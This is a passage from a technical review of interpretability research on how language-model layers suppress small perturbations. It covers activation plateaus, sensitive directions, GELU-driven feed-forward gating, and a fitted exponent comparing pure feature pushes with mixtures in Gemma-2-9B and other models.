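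A negative result from the fourth control would be hard to interpret, because later layers can repair the damage. After Tuomi removed the constant component at layer 6, the model rebuilt it over the next 12 to 16 layers. Removing it at every measured layer from layer 6 onwards did about three times as much damage as removing it at layer 6 alone. The similar maxima in different layers suggest that several layers of GPT-2 amplify the same direction. If they do, removing the gating from only one of them could make the gating look unimportant.

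## Do perturbation experiments find the same suppression of noise?

The amplification score measures slopes inside a single layer. A more direct test is to disturb an activation and measure how much of the disturbance survives in later layers. If feed-forward layers suppress noise, small disturbances should fade and large ones should persist. Direction should matter too, because a push along one feature resembles a real signal, while a push of the same length spread over hundreds of features resembles interference.

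### Plateaus around real activations

In July 2024, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel ran this test on GPT-2 small. They gave the model ten tokens of web text, took the last token's residual stream after the first block, and rotated it towards a random direction without changing its length. They then ran the remaining layers and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. For real activations, the probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. Researchers call this flat region around a real activation an activation plateau. There was no plateau when they started from artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution.

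Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, interpolated linearly between the activations of two prompts. In Qwen2-0.5B, when the first prompt ended in "the street was very" and the second in "the street was in", the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, jumped, and then stayed close to the second's. When the prompts instead ended in "mist" and "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

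The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training. In models with random weights, the output changed almost linearly, so the shape of the activation function alone does not produce the plateaus. Janiak and colleagues report similar results for the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families, but not for Gemma.

A plateau need not mean that a model is removing interference. Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote Hänni's paper, argued that any model that represents concepts as directions and behaves correctly should show results like Heimersheim and Mendel's, even without superposition. Heimersheim agreed that the results did not require superposition, but thought they still required some form of error correction.

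### A flaw in the test of sensitive directions

Heimersheim and Mendel also found that moving towards another real activation changed the predictions at a shorter distance than moving towards an artificial activation drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones. They suggested that two real activations differ in relatively few features, so the change in each feature is large enough not to be suppressed.

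Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this comparison. A step from activation A towards activation B follows the direction B − A, so it also removes part of A. They repeated the test on about 2 million tokens at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, using directions that did not involve A. Steps along the difference between two unrelated real activations had almost the same effect as steps along the difference between two artificial ones. Much of the earlier 2024 result may therefore come from removing part of A, and Heimersheim has since said he is less confident in it.

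Both kinds of difference still changed the output more than uniformly random directions did. Sensitivity, like the amplification score, therefore seems to depend on how widely activations vary along a direction. SAE features also had more effect than uniformly random directions, but whether they had more effect than the artificial differences depended on the type of autoencoder and how many features it used per token.

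### Feed-forward layers create the plateaus

In October 2025, Matthew Shinkle and Heimersheim looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. They used prompts that differ only in the last word, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in", and moved the last token's activation in small steps from one to the other. At each step they recorded the relative distance

|x − A| / (|x − A| + |x − B|)

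where x is the model's output at that step, and A and B are its outputs for the two prompts. The distance runs from 0 at the first prompt to 1 at the second. Some pairs gave nearly straight lines, and others gave two plateaus with a sudden jump between them.

The researchers then froze one type of component in every layer by holding its output at the average over all the steps. Freezing the attention layers had little effect on the curves, but freezing the feed-forward layers removed the plateaus completely.

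A chain of linear steps could not produce a plateau, and with attention frozen, the main nonlinear steps left are GELU and layer normalisation. Shinkle and Heimersheim also tested a version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation, and its curves were almost identical, so GELU is the likely source of the plateau. The evidence is not quite complete, because fine-tuning might have led other parts of that version to replace what normalisation did.

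The Jacobians of the feed-forward layers fit this explanation. Their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squared entries) peaked where the output jumped. More neurons per unit of distance moved also changed the sign of their output there. The response is flat near both prompts and steep between them. This resembles Hänni and colleagues' rounding step more than a noise gate, which has no upper plateau.

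No single layer needs to do much of this. In GPT-2 Large, every extra layer between the disturbance and the measurement made the plateaus flatter and the jump sharper. To see how small effects compound, let t be the position between the two prompts, from 0 to 1, and suppose that each layer changes it to

t − 0.2·sin(2πt)/(2π)

This function has a slope of 0.8 at either prompt and 1.2 halfway between them, so one layer barely acts as a gate. After ten layers, the slopes are 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11 and 1.2¹⁰ = 6.2. A point 20% of the way from one prompt to the other ends up at less than 3%, while points at 45% and 55% move apart to 24% and 76%. Strong suppression across a whole model is therefore compatible with the finding that a linear map can replace many single layers with little loss in performance.

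### Comparing pure directions with mixtures

Gates for particular features should suppress some perturbations and not others. In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested for this selectivity in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* by comparing a push along one candidate feature with a push split between two. If a model has separate thresholds for gender and wealth, for example, a push split evenly between the two features might stay below both thresholds, while an equally long push along either feature alone would cross its threshold.

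They assume that later activations respond to a push v by moving a distance of

R(v) = F(Σ wᵢ|fᵢ·v|ᵖ)

where the f's are the directions that the model treats specially, each w is the model's sensitivity to one of them, and F turns the sum into a distance. For two perpendicular directions, we can choose units so that a push of size 1 along either one just reaches the edge of the plateau. A mixed push with components x and y then reaches the edge when

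|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1

With p = 2 this is a circle, so only the total length of the push matters and a pure direction has no advantage over a mixture. With p = 4, an even mixture reaches the edge when both components are 0.84, a total length of 1.19. As p grows, the curve approaches a square, where each direction has an independent threshold and an even mixture reaches the edge at a length of 1.41. In general, an even mixture reaches the edge at a length of 2^(1/2 − 1/p), which exceeds 1 whenever p is above 2.

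When p = 2, unequal sensitivities do not make every feature direction stand out. If the weights are 4 and 1, a push of length 1 gives a sum of 4 along the first direction, 1 along the second and 2.5 along an even mixture, so the mixture disturbs the model more than the second feature does. The sum is a quadratic form, vᵀAv, which has at most 768 nonzero eigenvalues in 768 dimensions, so it cannot make 20,000 separate directions stand out.

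An exponent above 2 can do this if the features are nearly perpendicular, but it may fail if several features share a plane. With three features 120 degrees apart, equal weights and p = 3, the sum is 1.25 along each feature and 1.30 halfway between a feature and the reverse of its neighbor, so the mixtures would have a stronger effect than the features themselves.

### The exponents in Gemma-2-9B

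The main experiments rotate the last token's activation at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and measure how far the residual stream moves at layer 40, near the end of the model. For each pair of directions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a range of mixtures, found the angle at which the median movement over 30 short prompts crossed a threshold, and fitted p to the results. Rotating by a given angle shrinks the original activation by the same factor whatever the direction, so this comparison avoids the flaw in the 2024 test.

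They tested three kinds of candidate features. The first kind was a set of 33 contrastive directions, which are differences between average activations for matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". These covered concepts such as tense and sentiment, as well as natural and programming languages. The second kind came from a sparse autoencoder, and the third from MELBO, which searches for directions that strongly disturb later layers.

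The strictest control was the "random difference", an average of 30 differences between unrelated real activations. It resembles a contrastive direction, except that the differences have no concept in common. The last column of the table follows from the formula for even mixtures.

| Directions | Mean exponent | 95% interval | Extra length needed by an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 6.2% |
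| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 4.3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 0.5% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 0.5% |

The candidate features have higher exponents than the controls, but the effect is small. Even for contrastive directions, an even mixture has to be only about 6% longer than a pure push, compared with 41% for fully independent thresholds. The interval for MELBO barely excludes 2. The medians for the three candidate types (2.30, 2.19 and 2.16) are also lower than the means, so some pairs with high exponents pull the averages up.

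The contrastive result holds when details of the method change. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the layers, the source of text, the threshold and the measure of disturbance, and also tried adding the push instead of rotating. They repeated the test in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. These repetitions used only contrastive directions, so the SAE result comes from one autoencoder in one model.

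### Why the true exponent could be higher

If contrastive directions only approximate the model's real features, the measured exponent should be too low. To check this, the researchers gradually turned 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

They also applied the method to Vaintrob's denoising network, where the true features are known. With 1,024 neurons and between 4,096 and 16,384 features, the exponent was 3 to 3.4 along the true features. It fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true features. An exponent of 2.42 in a language model could therefore come from a poor estimate of a feature's direction, when the exponent along the true direction is much higher.

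This check shows that the method can detect selective suppression, but not how much suppression training produces. The network had built-in suppression of small values and otherwise random weights, and the researchers tuned only two scaling factors.

Crowding could also lower the measured exponent, because the fit ignores every feature except the two under test. Suppose a 768-dimensional space holds 20,000 equally important features in random directions, and the exponent in the formula for R is 2.42. A push of length 1 along one feature adds 1 to the sum through that feature, but its small overlaps with the other 19,999 add a total of about 7.7. Since the overlaps add nearly the same amount for pure and mixed pushes, they hide most of the difference between the two, and the fitted exponent would be about 2.04. With an exponent of 4, the overlaps would add 0.1. If features are this crowded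 and the formula is right, its exponent must be well above the measured one.

### Is the exponent a test for features?

An earlier post, *Finding features in transformers*, reported a result that seems to conflict with the exponent for SAE features. In Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, contrastive directions disturbed later layers at much smaller angles than random differences did, but SAE features mostly behaved like random differences. Both results can be true because the exponent compares each direction only with its own mixtures, after adjusting for how sensitive the model is to that direction. A model could respond weakly to two SAE features and even more weakly to a mixture of them. The post also mainly used the SAE features most active on each test prompt, whereas the June paper used the 33 most active across a large sample.

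A high exponent is not enough to identify a feature. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions that maximize the exponent and found some with high exponents that did not otherwise behave like features, though they describe this result as preliminary. Searching for the highest amplification scores has a similar problem, since it can return directions that score high only because the measure fails to exclude them.

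They had more trouble interpreting a low exponent. Ferreira da Silva later reported testing directions from J-lens, a tool that links directions to tokens, in layer 36 of Qwen3.6-27B. Across 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words, they found no sign that the model treats these directions specially, although contrastive directions in the same model passed the test. Since J-lens otherwise seems to work well, the result made them less confident in both J-lens and their own method.

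### Noise removal or a return to familiar activations

A model could also resist perturbations without a threshold for each feature. Real activations may occupy only a small part of activation space, and later layers may move stray activations back towards it. The June paper gives this as an alternative explanation.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found evidence for such a pull in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They moved along circles through pairs of activations and measured how much a block of several layers stretched or compressed each part of the circle. Between two real activations they found a barrier, a stretch of the circle where the layers push nearby points apart. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance mostly had no barrier between them. Barrier height separated real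 pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.94 to 0.98 (chance is 0.5).

Mean and covariance therefore cannot explain the barriers. The artificial activations also behaved more like real ones as they passed through more layers. Real activations usually grow a little in length at each layer, while artificial ones often shrink at first and then grow at a similar rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as the artificial activations moving towards more natural regions.

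*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features, using statistics of how those features normally occur. These resembled real activations more closely than simpler artificial ones did, but lacked the characteristic plateaus. This suggests that plausible SAE features are not enough to produce a plateau, though errors in the SAE's dictionary could also explain the result.

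A pull towards familiar activations might produce an exponent above 2 without any feature-specific gates. A contrastive direction leads from one group of real activations towards another, such as from English text towards French. An even mixture of "French" and "Haskell" might lead into an empty region between groups, and later layers would then pull the activation back. The random differences would not reveal this effect, because they don't lead towards a particular group.

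Comparing pairs of concepts that often occur together with pairs that rarely do would help distinguish the explanations. If the pull towards familiar activations were responsible, the exponent should be lower for concepts that combine naturally. Wealth and gender combine easily, and steering Gemma towards both poverty and femininity produced text about a homeless woman, but the exponent for this pair was 2.40, close to the average. This is some evidence for feature-specific thresholds, but it is only one pair.

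Another possibility is that layers undo changes made by earlier layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* found that in five of seven model families, layers partly correct the output of the layer before them, with a strength that depends on that output. If a layer always removed half of any disturbance, small and large ones would shrink by the same factor. That could explain a weak response, but not a plateau with a sharp edge.

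### How the exponent differs from the amplification score

The exponent and the amplification score can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a layer halves every push shorter than some length and leaves longer ones unchanged, regardless of direction. The score is positive along every direction because strong pushes get more local gain than weak ones, but the exponent is 2 because only the length of the push matters.

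The reverse can happen if the response is

R = (|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ)^(1/p)

with p above 2. Pure directions now have an advantage over mixtures, but along any one direction the response grows in direct proportion to the push. There is no threshold anywhere. An exponent above 2 is therefore evidence of a noise gate only in combination with a plateau, which shows that small pushes have disproportionately little effect.

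This difference could explain why principal components do well by one measure and not by the other. Vaintrob's amplification maxima in GPT-2 small lie mostly in the span of the top three principal components, but principal components in Gemma-2-9B have an exponent of about 2. A layer that boosts large components generally, without gates for particular features, would produce this combination. However, the two results come from different models, and directions in the span of a few principal components need not match any one of them. Measuring the exponent along Vaintrob's four maxima would be a fairer test.

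SAE features do better than random directions on both measures, but the measures cover different parts of a model. The score describes one feed-forward layer, while the exponent in Gemma describes the combined effect of 38 layers, including attention. An exponent above 2 could come from slight selectivity compounding over many layers or from strong selectivity in a few, and the exponent alone cannot distinguish these cases. Finlayson and colleagues found no significant difference between real and artificial activations in how much a single layer stretches the space around them, although the difference was clear over several layers. A single-layer measure such as the amplification score could therefore miss suppression that is obvious across the whole model.

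The perturbation test has an important advantage in the dispute over what the amplification score measures. The researcher chooses the size of every push, and the fit corrects for differences in sensitivity between the two directions, so the shape of the natural signal cannot raise the exponent as it can raise the score. The spread of activations is also unlikely to explain a high exponent, because random differences have the same covariance as real activations but an exponent of only 2.05.
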